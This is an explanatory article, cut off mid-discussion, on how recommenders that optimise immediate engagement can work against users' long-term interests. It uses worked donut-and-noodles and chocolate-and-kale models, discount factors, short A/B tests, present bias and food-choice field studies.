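# Short-sighted recommendation: how optimising for immediate engagement can work against what users want in the long run

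## The donut and noodles example, and the terms it needs

A recommender is software that repeatedly chooses which items to show a user, such as videos in a feed, songs in a playlist or dishes in a food app. Companies usually build recommenders to predict and increase immediate responses, such as clicks and orders, because these are plentiful and easy to record. People have long worried that the item most likely to get a response now may serve the user badly over weeks or years.

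Suppose a user leaves work on Monday planning to eat noodles. Her route passes a donut shop, and when the food app on her phone offers her a donut from it, she orders that instead. The app records the order as a success. The same thing happens every evening that week, so by Friday the log holds five donut orders and nothing to show that she had planned to eat something else each time.

This story is adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which uses a small grid of streets with two donut stores, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. One walker in the paper heads for the vegetarian cafe but ends up in a donut store beside her route. The noodle shop matters only in a variant where it is closed and the walker may not know it. Our version makes noodles, rather than the cafe, the alternative to the donut, and adds the app.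 In the original, an algorithm infers what a person values from her steps but never offers her anything.

Evans and colleagues mention social networks that select posts based on a person's past behaviour, and their slides for a talk on the work list film, job and dating recommendation among the applications. They also give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict that person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

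*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) contains the nearest published parallel to an app that offers the donut again. A party guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. The same inference would probably do no harm if the bowl held salad. The host means well, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume the same of the platform in their model. A company that wants only to make its users happy can still serve them badly if it treats everything they consume as a request for more.

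### The recommendation loop

The app first collects the time, the user's location, what she ordered before and what she scrolled past. It uses these data to choose either one item or a short list of items, called a slate by researchers. She orders, scrolls on or closes the app, and the app records her response. It then uses the recorded responses to update the estimates behind its next choice, immediately in some systems and in batches in others. The loop then repeats, with data that now include the effects of the app's last offer.

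A current example is the For You feed of the social network X. X's engineers released the feed's code on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to X's notes on the code, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and ranks them by a weighted combination of those predictions.

Sequential recommendation treats this loop as a series of choices, each of which can affect how the user responds later. Its standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. The state is everything about the user that affects her later responses, such as tiredness, craving or trust in the app, whether or not the system can observe it. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues,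 2019) represents the observable part with the user's declared interests, the time of day and a summary of which past recommendations she accepted or passed over. The reward is the number the recommender is trained to maximise. The paper uses the user's degree of engagement with an item, such as the time she spends on it. For the food app, the reward could be 1 for an order and 0 for no order.

The horizon is how far ahead the recommender counts reward. A common way to set it is the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 up to 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The recommender then tries to make this sum as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward from the present offer, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on:

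r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, an order three steps from now counts for about 0.73 of an order today. If γ is 0.5, it counts for one eighth. If γ is 0, only r₀ remains and the recommender is myopic, meaning it picks the item with the highest immediate reward and ignores its effect on later steps. In 2019, Ie and colleagues wrote that practical recommenders largely worked by predicting users' immediate response.

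Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, combined these parts into a model that closely resembles the donut and noodles example. It has two kinds of item, "Chocolate", which draws more immediate engagement, and "Kale", which draws less. The state is a single number between 0 and 1 that represents the user's overall satisfaction with the service, and the recommender cannot observe it. Each Kale recommendation raises the number a little, and each Chocolate recommendation lowers it. Expected engagement is the item's own appeal multiplied by the state, so a user who is repeatedly shown Chocolate responds less and less, even to Chocolate. The reward is always engagement. Kale is "nutritious" only in the sense that it brings in more engagement later, and the model has no variable for whether it improves the user's life.

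### Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, orders and return visits. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement of an item or service, which she usually gives after using it. Wellbeing is how well her life goes, and neither engagement nor satisfaction fully measures it.

Often all of them coincide. Suppose a user comes home hungry from a long swim, and the app suggests noodles from a nearby restaurant. She orders them and gives them five stars the next morning, and the meal was also just what her body needed.

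They can also differ completely. Suppose a user has high blood pressure without knowing it, and an app chooses which of three dinners to show her. She orders the donut most readily, but the next day she gives her highest rating to noodles in a very salty broth. A salad would benefit her most over the years, but she seldom orders it and finds it dull. The app will show her the donut if it maximises orders and the noodles if it maximises ratings. It would show her the salad only if it had some information about her blood pressure.

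Engineers nevertheless work mostly with engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Christakopoulou and colleagues (2025) object that clicks and viewing time capture what users do and can miss what they say they want. Engineers could instead ask users directly. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Xu, Badam and colleagues, 2021) reports that surveys after consumption add information that engagement data lack. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies in which survey answers matched users' preferences better than behaviour did. But survey answers are scarce,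 while platforms record every scroll.

How can the same person order one dish and rate another more highly? Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, offer a compact model. For each user an item has an enrichment u, the value she really gets from it, and a temptation v, its pull at the moment of choice. She picks the option with the highest score

λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment. When she rates an item afterwards the same formula applies with a larger λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. Suppose the donut has u = 2 and v = 9, and the noodles have u = 7 and v = 3. With λ = 0.3 at the shop window the donut scores 6.9 and the noodles 4.2, and she orders the donut. With λ = 0.8 the next morning the donut scores 3.4 and the noodles 6.2. Her rating lies closer to enrichment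 than her order does, but temptation still has some weight in it, so even a satisfaction survey is a proxy.

In the example, "unhealthy" stands for whatever the user herself would reject on reflection, such as a third hour of videos or a pair of shoes she will send back. Anwar and colleagues define enrichment just as broadly, as whatever the user genuinely wishes to get, which can differ from person to person. The value of a recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. By their account, a good film is an improvement for someone who would have spent the evening scrolling through bad news, but a poor outcome for a student with an exam to prepare for.

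Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose to side with the reflective judgement. They model the user as an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and count only the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's actual ones. Anyone who gives impulses some weight too will find fewer cases of harm. On either view, some people do want the donut. A user who enjoys it and would stand by the choice the next morning has lost nothing, and an app that steered her towards noodles would be imposing someone else's preferences on her.

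### Four causes and one log

Suppose, however, that the user in the story would on reflection have preferred the noodles. Four different causes could have produced the bad outcome, alone or together:

- Short horizon: the app's reward covers only the next order, so the donut's effect on her later visits plays no part in the choice.
- Nearby temptation: she prefers noodles in the afternoon and the donut when it is ten steps away, although she has learned nothing new in between.
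- Misread choices: the app's estimate of what she wants is wrong, because it treats every order as a sign of what she values.
- Changed wants: the repeated offers give her a lasting taste for donuts that she did not have before.

In the story's log, the app offers her a donut on five evenings, and she orders it each time. The log fits a short horizon if the donuts leave her sluggish and slightly annoyed with the app, and she will delete it in a month. The company would then lose many future orders, but a reward that counts only tonight's order leaves out that loss.

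Nearby temptation produces the same five lines if she resolves every afternoon to walk past the window and every evening fails to.

An app can misread a user's choices even when weakness of will played no part in them. Perhaps the noodle shop closed for repairs on Monday and the donut was the best dinner left. An app without data on closures will treat five choices of donuts as a preference for donuts over noodles, and will keep offering donuts after the noodle shop reopens.

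In the case of changed wants, she took the donut on Monday because it was at the top of the screen, and by Friday she is thinking about donuts from lunchtime onwards. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) includes a simulated environment in which recommendations themselves change users' preferences, on the grounds that people may become more interested in a topic through repeated exposure. This is a modelling assumption and does not show how often real users change in this way.

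A recommender can fail users by planning over too short a horizon or by maximising the wrong quantity, and these causes are separable. Anwar and colleagues prove that in their model, where temptation can lead users to worse items in any round, a recommender can maximise total enrichment over all rounds by looking only one round ahead. The proof assumes that the recommender knows the enrichment and temptation of every option, and in the model the user's tastes do not change with what she consumes. Under those conditions, planning further ahead would not help her, and an engagement-driven app fails her because it maximises engagement instead of enrichment.

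A worthy recommendation, like the noodles, helps only if the user takes it up, and that depends on what else is available. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD-by-post service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight with little else to do.

To tell the causes apart, an investigator would need facts from outside the log: what the user says she wants at lunchtime and again the next morning, whether the noodle shop was open, whether similar users who never saw the offers also came to crave donuts, and who still uses the app after several months. Evans and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their grid, where a few observed steps often fit several explanations. The five orders would also fit a user who has no problem, but changed her mind at the window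 on Monday and has been happy with that choice since.

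## What makes a recommender short-sighted

A recommender is myopic if it always chooses the item with the highest expected immediate reward and considers nothing else, whatever that item turns out to be. A myopic food app, for example, will offer noodles on any evening when it expects noodles to bring the highest immediate reward.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty cans. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Recharging collects no cans, so a short-sighted robot would never do it as long as waiting brings in any cans.

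### A fresh user and a tired user

A food app has much the same problem if donuts leave its user tired. Suppose she is either fresh or tired each evening and always takes the one dish the app offers. The reward is a measure of engagement, such as how much she orders.

| User tonight | Offer | Reward tonight | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Donuts | 10 | Tired |
| Fresh | Noodles | 6 | Fresh |
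| Tired | Donuts | 4 | Tired |
| Tired | Noodles | 1 | Fresh |

A myopic app offers donuts every evening because they earn more that night than noodles do, whether the user is fresh (10 against 6) or tired (4 against 1). It earns 10 on the first evening and 4 on every evening after that. Two other strategies earn more in the long run. Offering donuts when she is fresh and noodles when she is tired earns 10 and 1 on alternate evenings, an average of 5.5. Always offering noodles to a user who starts fresh earns 6 every evening.

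How far ahead must the app count before it stops doing this? The answer depends on the discount factor γ, and the tired user is the place to start. Donuts for ever are worth

4 + 4γ + 4γ² + … = 4/(1 − γ)

Alternating, which for a tired user begins with noodles, is worth

1 + 10γ + γ² + 10γ³ + … = (1 + 10γ)/(1 − γ²)

Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), alternating is better when 1 + 10γ > 4(1 + γ), that is, when γ > 0.5.

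For a fresh user, alternating begins with donuts and is worth (10 + γ)/(1 − γ²), while noodles for ever are worth 6/(1 − γ). Noodles are better when 6(1 + γ) is greater than 10 + γ, which means when γ is above 0.8. The remaining rule, noodles for a fresh user and donuts for a tired one, is not the best at any value of γ. The best policy (the rule that fixes the offer in each state) is therefore always donuts below 0.5, alternation from 0.5 to 0.8, and always noodles above 0.8. These are the discounted totals for a user who starts fresh:

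| γ | Always donuts | Alternating | Always noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.7 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 46.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 |

An app with γ = 0.4 gives tomorrow's order some weight, so it is not myopic by the definition, but it still offers donuts every evening, as a myopic app would.

The far-sighted app's preference for noodles also depends on the numbers. If a fresh user's donuts brought in 12 instead of 10, alternating would average 6.5 an evening, more than the 6 from noodles, and no γ below 1 would make the app offer noodles every night. If donuts raised her later demand for donuts, a longer horizon could strengthen the case for offering them. The model shows that a longer horizon can earn the company more, but not that the user gets what she would have chosen on reflection.

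### Where short horizons come from

An engineer can make a recommender myopic by setting γ to 0. More often, the system has no γ because it learns to predict a label, the recorded outcome of each past offer. If the label is whether the user clicked, and the system ranks items by predicted clicks, it chooses the highest immediate reward, even if nobody describes its goal that way.

X's feed uses a richer set of labels. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the ranking model predicts fifteen responses to each post, including likes, replies, time spent on the post, blocks and reports. The negative responses help the system avoid posts that a user dislikes immediately. They help less with a post that she enjoys tonight but leaves her a little more tired of the feed. The weights on the predictions could account for some later value, since following an author, for example,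 affects what she sees afterwards. But a score based on responses to one post captures later effects only to the extent that those responses are a proxy for them.

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) wrote in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most practical recommenders of any importance did local, myopic optimisation for individual users. They also objected that such systems ignore how a recommendation to one user affects other users and the people who make the content.

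Treating each session as a separate episode can also make a recommender short-sighted. Reinforcement learning often divides experience into episodes, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* specifies that each new episode begins independently of how the last one ended. That holds for separate games of chess, but a user who ends one session tired may still be tired when she next opens the app.

Suppose the app makes three offers per session and maximises the session's total, with no discounting. For a fresh user the best plan is noodles, noodles, donuts, which earns 22. The last offer is donuts because the app ignores everything after the session. The user therefore starts the next session tired, and the same plan is still the best but earns only 17. Every later session also earns 17, while offering only noodles from the start would have earned 18 per session. In the long run, an app that plans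 three steps ahead in this way does worse than one that never offers donuts.

One remedy is to add a bonus at the end of each session that depends on the state in which the session leaves the user. In this model, the correct bonus for leaving her fresh is 5, because a fresh user brings in 22 during the next session and a tired one brings in 17. Any bonus above 4 would be enough to change the last offer. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2022) built an algorithm on this idea in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. Its bonus approximates how recommendations change users' behaviour from one session to the next. On four recommendation tasks, the algorithm could outperform several alternatives, including methods that learned from immediate proxies such as clicks.

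An attribution window has a similar effect. This is the period after an offer during which the company credits later events to that offer. If the window covers one evening, donuts for a fresh user get credit for 10 and noodles for 6. If the company extends the window to the next evening, and the app still offers donuts by default, donuts get credit for 10 + 4 = 14 and noodles for 6 + 10 = 16. The extra evening reverses the ranking here, but a two-day window would not capture harm that takes months to appear.

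The last source of short-sightedness is the A/B test, which lies outside the recommender. Companies randomly assign users to two or more versions of a system and compare the results to decide which version to launch. A company could build a far-sighted recommender and then reject it because the test was too short. Suppose each step in the donut model lasts a week, and one group of fresh users gets donuts while the other gets noodles. After two weeks the donut group has produced 14 per user and the noodle group 12, so the company launches donuts. The totals are level at 18 after three weeks, and after four the noodle group leads by 24 to 22.

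Online platforms' experiments are often short. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities said that experiments typically last between three days and three months. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. It describes the standard problem as using seven days of data on clicks, likes, return visits and similar behaviour to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users after six months.

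Most of the experts thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. The best systematic evidence they cite comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests of the company's personalisation algorithms with results from the full 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and following the forecasts would never have meant launching a version that the full data showed to be significantly worse.

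That result is reassuring about many everyday changes, but it has limits. In roughly four fifths of the comparisons, the 63-day effect was not statistically significant, so much of the agreement was on there being no detectable effect. The forecast also missed about a third of the versions that the full data would have favoured. The long-term outcome was an average over all 63 days, so it included the 14 days used to make the forecast and left out anything that happened after two months.

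The exceptions the experts listed include changes to content quality or relevance, which matter most for the donut problem, as well as aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality rules, and removing the rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, so a one-month test would have favoured the clickbait. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

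### A recommender that builds goodwill and spends it

In the donut model one evening of noodles fully restores the user. The chocolate and kale model of Mladenov and colleagues is closer to the Facebook case, because satisfaction with the service changes gradually. It tracks a quantity p, the user's net exposure to good recommendations. After each recommendation, p changes as follows:

p ← βp + 1 after kale

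p ← βp − 1 after chocolate

The number β, from 0 up to 1, determines how much of the past carries over. It also keeps p between −1/(1 − β) and 1/(1 − β). Satisfaction is then

s(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−τp))

where τ sets how strongly satisfaction responds to exposure. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. It is one half when p is 0, rises with kale and falls with chocolate. Because p has limits, satisfaction levels off short of 1 after a long run of kale and above 0 after a long run of chocolate. Expected engagement is s multiplied by the item's own appeal, written μ.

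In one of their experiments Mladenov and colleagues set β to 0.9, τ to 0.25, and μ to 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale. With these values a new user, for whom p is 0, gives 4 for a chocolate and 1 for a kale. A myopic recommender offers chocolate, and it always will, since 8s is greater than 2s at any level of satisfaction. As it does so p falls towards −10 and satisfaction towards 0.08. The formulas imply these long-run averages for four simple policies, leaving out random noise:

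| Policy | Average engagement per step | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always chocolate | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Always kale | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| Alternating | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Two kale, then one chocolate | 2.86 | 0.70 |

Always offering kale earns three times as much as always offering chocolate, but both mixed policies earn more than either of these. Mladenov and colleagues computed the best recommendation at each level of satisfaction, assuming the recommender could observe it. Kale was better up to a certain level of satisfaction, and chocolate was better above it.

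Under the engagement formula, choosing kale over chocolate lowers immediate engagement by 6s, where s is the user's satisfaction. The loss is less than 0.5 for a thoroughly dissatisfied user, who hardly responds to anything, and about 5.5 for a very satisfied one. The satisfaction curve is also nearly flat at the top, so one more kale adds little to the satisfaction of a user who is already near it. A recommender that maximises long-run engagement therefore gives a dissatisfied user kale until her satisfaction recovers, then switches to chocolate, which lowers it again.

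The donut app does the same when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8. It offers a tired user noodles until she is fresh, then offers her donuts.

Such a recommender serves its users much better than a myopic one does, but it still leaves them much less satisfied than they could be, because it raises satisfaction only insofar as that increases engagement. Of the four policies in the table, the one with the highest engagement leaves average satisfaction at 0.70, whereas always offering kale would raise it to 0.92. The gap in long-run value between the two items is also small at every level of satisfaction, which is one reason long-run effects are hard to learn from data.

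### A short horizon or the wrong reward

The chocolate and kale recommender has a long horizon and a doubtful reward, but a recommender can also have a short horizon and a sound reward. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes a system that advises workers to rest, drink water or take some other break. Its goal is to maintain their health and productivity over time, and each break counts as a small loss of productivity. The paper solves the problem with two methods, one that plans only two steps ahead and recalculates at every step, and one that uses reinforcement learning to take the long run into account.

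Combining the two horizons with the two rewards gives four cases:

| | Reward is engagement | Reward includes the user's health |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | A feed ranks posts by predicted likes, replies and reading time | The workplace system plans breaks two steps ahead |
| Long horizon | The chocolate and kale recommender restores goodwill and then spends it | The workplace system learns which breaks pay off in the long run |

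The reward in the right-hand column only approximates the right one. Productivity matters to the employer at least as much as to the worker, who might prefer more breaks than the system recommends. A short horizon can also do harm with this reward. A break takes up working time immediately, while much of its benefit to health may come later, so a fully myopic version of the system could recommend too few breaks even if its designers meant well.

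An engineer who sees that a food app offers too many donuts might lengthen its horizon by raising γ. With the original numbers, this works once γ passes 0.8. The app then offers noodles every evening, although its reward is still engagement. But if offering donuts to a fresh user gives a reward of 12, the app will still make the user tired every other day, however close to 1 the engineer sets γ. If the user would rather not be tired at all, the fault lies in the reward, because tiredness affects the app's total reward only through what the user orders.

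A two-step plan can also achieve more if the system replans at every step, as the workplace system does. In the original donut model, with no discounting, an app that plans two evenings and carries out both alternates between noodles and donuts, for an average of 5.5. If it instead makes a new two-evening plan every evening, the plan always starts with noodles and leaves donuts for the second evening. The app replans before that evening comes, so it offers noodles every time and averages the full 6.

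### What short-sightedness costs

A short-sighted recommender sometimes earns as much reward as a far-sighted one. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out, if an action affects only the immediate reward, maximising each reward separately also maximises the total. An app at a motorway service station that will never serve the same driver again loses no future reward by offering whatever she is most likely to buy. Even if a user's state changes, so that she wants soup in winter and salad in summer, a short-sighted app will do as well as any other as long as its offers don't influence those changes.

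Myopic choice, also called greedy choice, can be optimal even when offers affect the user. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) studies users who tire of an item when they get it repeatedly and recover their taste for it after a rest. Each item has a base reward and a satiation level. An offer raises the item's satiation, which fades by a fixed proportion at each step. The reward is the base reward minus a multiple of the current satiation.

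Suppose an app has two noodle dishes, ramen and udon. Each has a base reward of 6, which falls to 5 if the user had the same dish the evening before. The greedy app picks the dish with the higher current reward each night. It offers ramen on Monday and udon on Tuesday. By Wednesday ramen has recovered to 5.5 and udon is at 5, so the app offers ramen again, and it continues to alternate between the two.

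Liu and colleagues prove that greedy choice, which always recommends the item with the highest immediate reward, is optimal over any number of steps, provided that all items have the same base reward, cause the same satiation and recover at the same rate, with no randomness in the process. When items are identical in these ways, the one with the highest immediate reward is the one that has gone longest without being recommended, so greedy choice spaces out the repeats as well as any plan could.

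The guarantee no longer holds when items differ. Liu and colleagues give a family of counterexamples, and this is a small one. Over three evenings, the app can offer noodles, worth 6, or a curry with a base reward of 6.75. Satiation lowers the curry's reward by 0.5 on a second evening in a row and by 0.75 on a third. The greedy app offers curry on the first two evenings, for 6.75 and 6.25, and on the third evening both dishes are worth 6, so its total is 19. If it had offered noodles on the second evening, the curry would have recovered to 6.5 by the third, for a total of 19.25, so the greedy choice loses little more than 1% here.

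Losses can be far larger when a bad recommendation makes users leave. In an example from *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), a recommender chooses between two categories of content without knowing which of two equally common types a new user belongs to. A user who dislikes a recommendation does not come back. The first type likes category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. For the second type, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.81.

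Category B pleases 80% of new users and category A only 52.5%, so a myopic recommender starts with B and keeps offering it. Users then like an average of 4.01 recommendations before leaving. The best policy is to offer A every time, which raises the average to 9.55. The paper also proves that, for some sets of users and categories, the best policy can outperform the myopic one by any factor, however large.

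But in the example, only users of the first type gain from the best policy. They like 19 recommendations on average, compared with fewer than 4 under the myopic policy. Most users of the second type leave after a single recommendation, and the average number they like falls from more than 4 to about 0.1.

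## Why people give in to an option they pass on the way

Users can be short-sighted too. The nearby temptation in the donut story is an example of what economists call time inconsistency, which means preferring one option in advance and another when the moment comes, without having learned anything new. This can happen without any change in the user's tastes, and it happened long before recommenders existed.

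### Discounting that reverses a choice

Suppose first that a person discounts future pleasures as the donut app discounted its rewards, by a constant factor γ for each step of delay. A low γ makes her impatient, but it cannot make her change her mind as she walks. Each minute brings both meals a minute closer and raises their values by the same proportion, so she still prefers the meal she preferred at the start.

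Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists proposed in the 1960s and 1970s to describe how animals respond to delay, instead multiplies the value of something at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how impatient the person is. This factor falls steeply at first and then flattens. If k is 1 and d counts days, moving a pleasure from today to tomorrow halves its value, but moving it from day 30 to day 31 takes off only about 3%. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person who discounts in this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, she takes the $100 after all, a switch known as a preference reversal.

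O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give a simple reason to doubt that people discount at a constant rate. At a constant rate, someone who cared just 1% more about today than about tomorrow would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. Nobody is that impatient over a year, although many people are noticeably impatient over a day. They also warn that money makes a poor test, because people with savings or credit don't have to wait for a payment before spending it. Food is a better test, because people have to eat it to enjoy it.

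### The walk past the donut shop

Suppose the user sets off for a noodle shop six minutes away, by a street that passes a donut shop after four. A donut gives her 10 units of pleasure at once and costs her 6 a minute later, when she feels slightly sick. Noodles give her 2 at once and 7 a minute later. Without any discounting the donut is worth 4 and the noodles 9. (Real after-effects take longer than a minute, but short delays keep the arithmetic simple.)

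She discounts by 1/(1 + d), with d in minutes. At the start of the walk the two meals are worth

donut: 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.00

noodles: 2/7 + 7/8 = 1.16

so she prefers the noodles. The same calculation at each later minute gives:

| Minutes walked | Donut | Noodles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| 4, at the donut shop | 7.00 | 2.42 |

Her preference flips when she is a little under three minutes from the donut shop. From far away, she discounts the donut's pleasure and the sickness that follows almost equally, so the sickness cancels much of the pleasure. At the door, she counts the pleasure in full but the sickness at only half its value.

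With a constant discount factor γ, the comparison reduces to 10 − 6γ for the donut versus γ²(2 + 7γ) for the noodles, however far she has already walked. If γ is above about 0.82, she wants the noodles all the way, and if it is lower, she wants the donut from the start.

Economists mostly use a simpler formula than the hyperbolic one. It counts immediate pleasure in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β below 1, and by a constant discount factor δ for each step of delay. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, the donut is worth 2 and the noodles 4.5 at every point before the shop. At the door, the donut jumps to 7 while the noodles stay at 4.5. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this version is closer to the psychology, because most of the inconsistency seems to concern the present moment, though they concede that little evidence compares the two formulas directly. If they are right, even a short wait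 before the donut becomes available could be enough to keep the user to the plan, whereas on the hyperbolic curve the user already prefers the donut two minutes before reaching the shop.

### Naive and sophisticated users

Her choice at the start depends on whether she foresees that her ranking of the meals will flip. A naive user assumes it will stay the same. She compares 1.16 with 1.00, takes the direct street and expects to walk past the donut shop, but when she reaches it four minutes later, she goes in.

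A sophisticated user has the same tastes and discounting, but she knows that if she takes the direct street to the noodle shop, she will have the donut instead. She therefore chooses between the donut, worth 1.00 from the start, and noodles reached by a longer street that avoids the donut shop. If the longer street takes seven minutes, the noodles are worth 2/8 + 7/9 = 1.03, and she takes the detour. If it takes eight minutes, they are worth 2/9 + 7/10 = 0.92, and she chooses the donut.

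In Evans and colleagues' grid, the walker who ends up in a donut store is naive. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes the long way round to the vegetarian cafe. Without that route, she would walk straight to the nearer donut store, unless she liked the cafe enough to correctly predict that she could resist the donuts.

An extra minute on the side street therefore changes what the sophisticated user eats. Swapping the two shops changes the outcome for the naive user as well. With the noodle shop four minutes away and the donut shop six, she values noodles more than the donut both at the start (1.57 to 0.68) and at the noodle shop's door (5.50 to 1.83), so she eats noodles without any struggle. The versions of the walk differ only in the layout of the streets, with her tastes and impatience held constant.

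The cut-off between seven and eight minutes depends on the formula. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the noodles are worth 4.5 whichever detour she takes and the donut is worth 2, so she would accept the eight-minute street too.

Foresight can hurt as well as help. The textbook chapter *Sophisticated present bias* gives an example with three films: an adequate one today worth 6, a good one next week worth 10 and a great one in two weeks worth 16, with β at 0.5 and δ at 1. The naive viewer plans to wait for the great film, which is worth 8 to her today, but a week later she gives in and watches the good one. The sophisticated viewer foresees this, so she compares the adequate film, worth 6, with the good film, worth 5 to her today. She watches the adequate film, the worst of the three. With unpleasant tasks, foresight helps instead. In another example from the chapter, a library fine grows from $10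 to $15 to $25 as the borrower puts off paying. The naive borrower delays twice and pays $25, while the sophisticated one foresees the delays and pays $10 at once.

A sophisticated user may also look for a commitment device, something that removes a later option or penalises choosing it. If she could order and pay for the noodles before leaving, with no way to cancel, she could take the direct street and the plan would be worth the full 1.16, more than any detour.

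### Routes through an app

In an app, the designers and the recommender determine what the user passes on the way. The order of items works like the order of shops on a street. If a food app shows donuts first and noodles two screens further down, more of its users will order donuts than if it showed the same dishes in the reverse order.

Autoplay starts the next episode immediately, while the benefit of going to bed doesn't arrive until the next morning. Notifications put a tempting option one tap away from a user who may not otherwise have come across it. If an app's home screen opens on a feed, she has to pass the feed even when she opened the app to answer a message.

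Queues, advance orders and limits can act as detours around temptation. If she orders at lunchtime and the kitchen treats the order as final, she has chosen before the noodles can tempt her. A list of saved films protects her less, because she can ignore it when she picks a film, just as the naive walker dropped her plan at the door. The list helps more if she can open it without first passing a row of tempting alternatives. A daily time limit is like closing the donut shop, provided that she cannot lift the limit with one tap, though field trials would have to show how well such limits work in practice.

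If a recommender is rewarded for orders, sending users on such detours increases its reward only if regret would otherwise make them order less later. This holds however far ahead the recommender optimises.

### Choosing now and choosing for later

To find out whether people reverse their choices in this way, researchers ask them to choose in advance and then let them choose again when the time comes. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, did this with 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees did not know they were in an experiment and thought somebody was giving away free snacks. They chose one to receive in a week: an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar, crisps or coated nuts. A week later the experimenters came back and told them they could have any snack they wanted. Many felt they ought to stick to their first choice,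 so the experimenters showed them a list of names with no record of anyone's choice.

Of the 200 people, 99 chose fruit in advance. When the snacks arrived, between 62% and 82% of them, depending on the group, took an unhealthy snack instead. At most 8% of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

The experimenters varied how hungry people were by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and they set the time separately for each of the two choices. Among people who were to get their snack after lunch, 74% chose fruit if they had just eaten when they chose, but only 56% did if they were hungry. People plan for a future self who feels roughly as they feel now, which is a different error from time inconsistency. But the reversals also appeared when both choices fell at the same time of day. Among people who had planned on fruit, 62% switched if they had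 just eaten both times and 82% switched if they were hungry both times, although that 82% is of only 11 people.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) studied a setting closer to a food app. They ran a free home delivery service with grocery stores in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, and 389 customers completed the programme, again without knowing it was an experiment. Each customer filled a ten-dollar basket from 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later the delivery person brought the basket and some surprise extra foods, and offered up to four exchanges. Every basket a customer could make by exchanging had been available the week before.

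Of the customers who had not committed to their order, 46% exchanged at least one item. Many exchanges left the balance between snacks and fruit and vegetables the same, but when customers did change it, 86% of the changes were towards snacks. The average effect was still modest, as a basket of ten items lost about a fifth of a fruit or vegetable item and gained roughly 60 calories. Counting the people who change their minds can therefore make the problem look bigger than measuring what they take home.

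Film rentals show a similar tendency on a still smaller scale. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post service. Customers kept an ordered queue of films they wanted, held three discs at a time and paid no late fees. They chose films for the queue in advance, but could decide in the moment which of the discs at home to watch first. The researchers inferred the viewing order from the order in which customers returned the discs.

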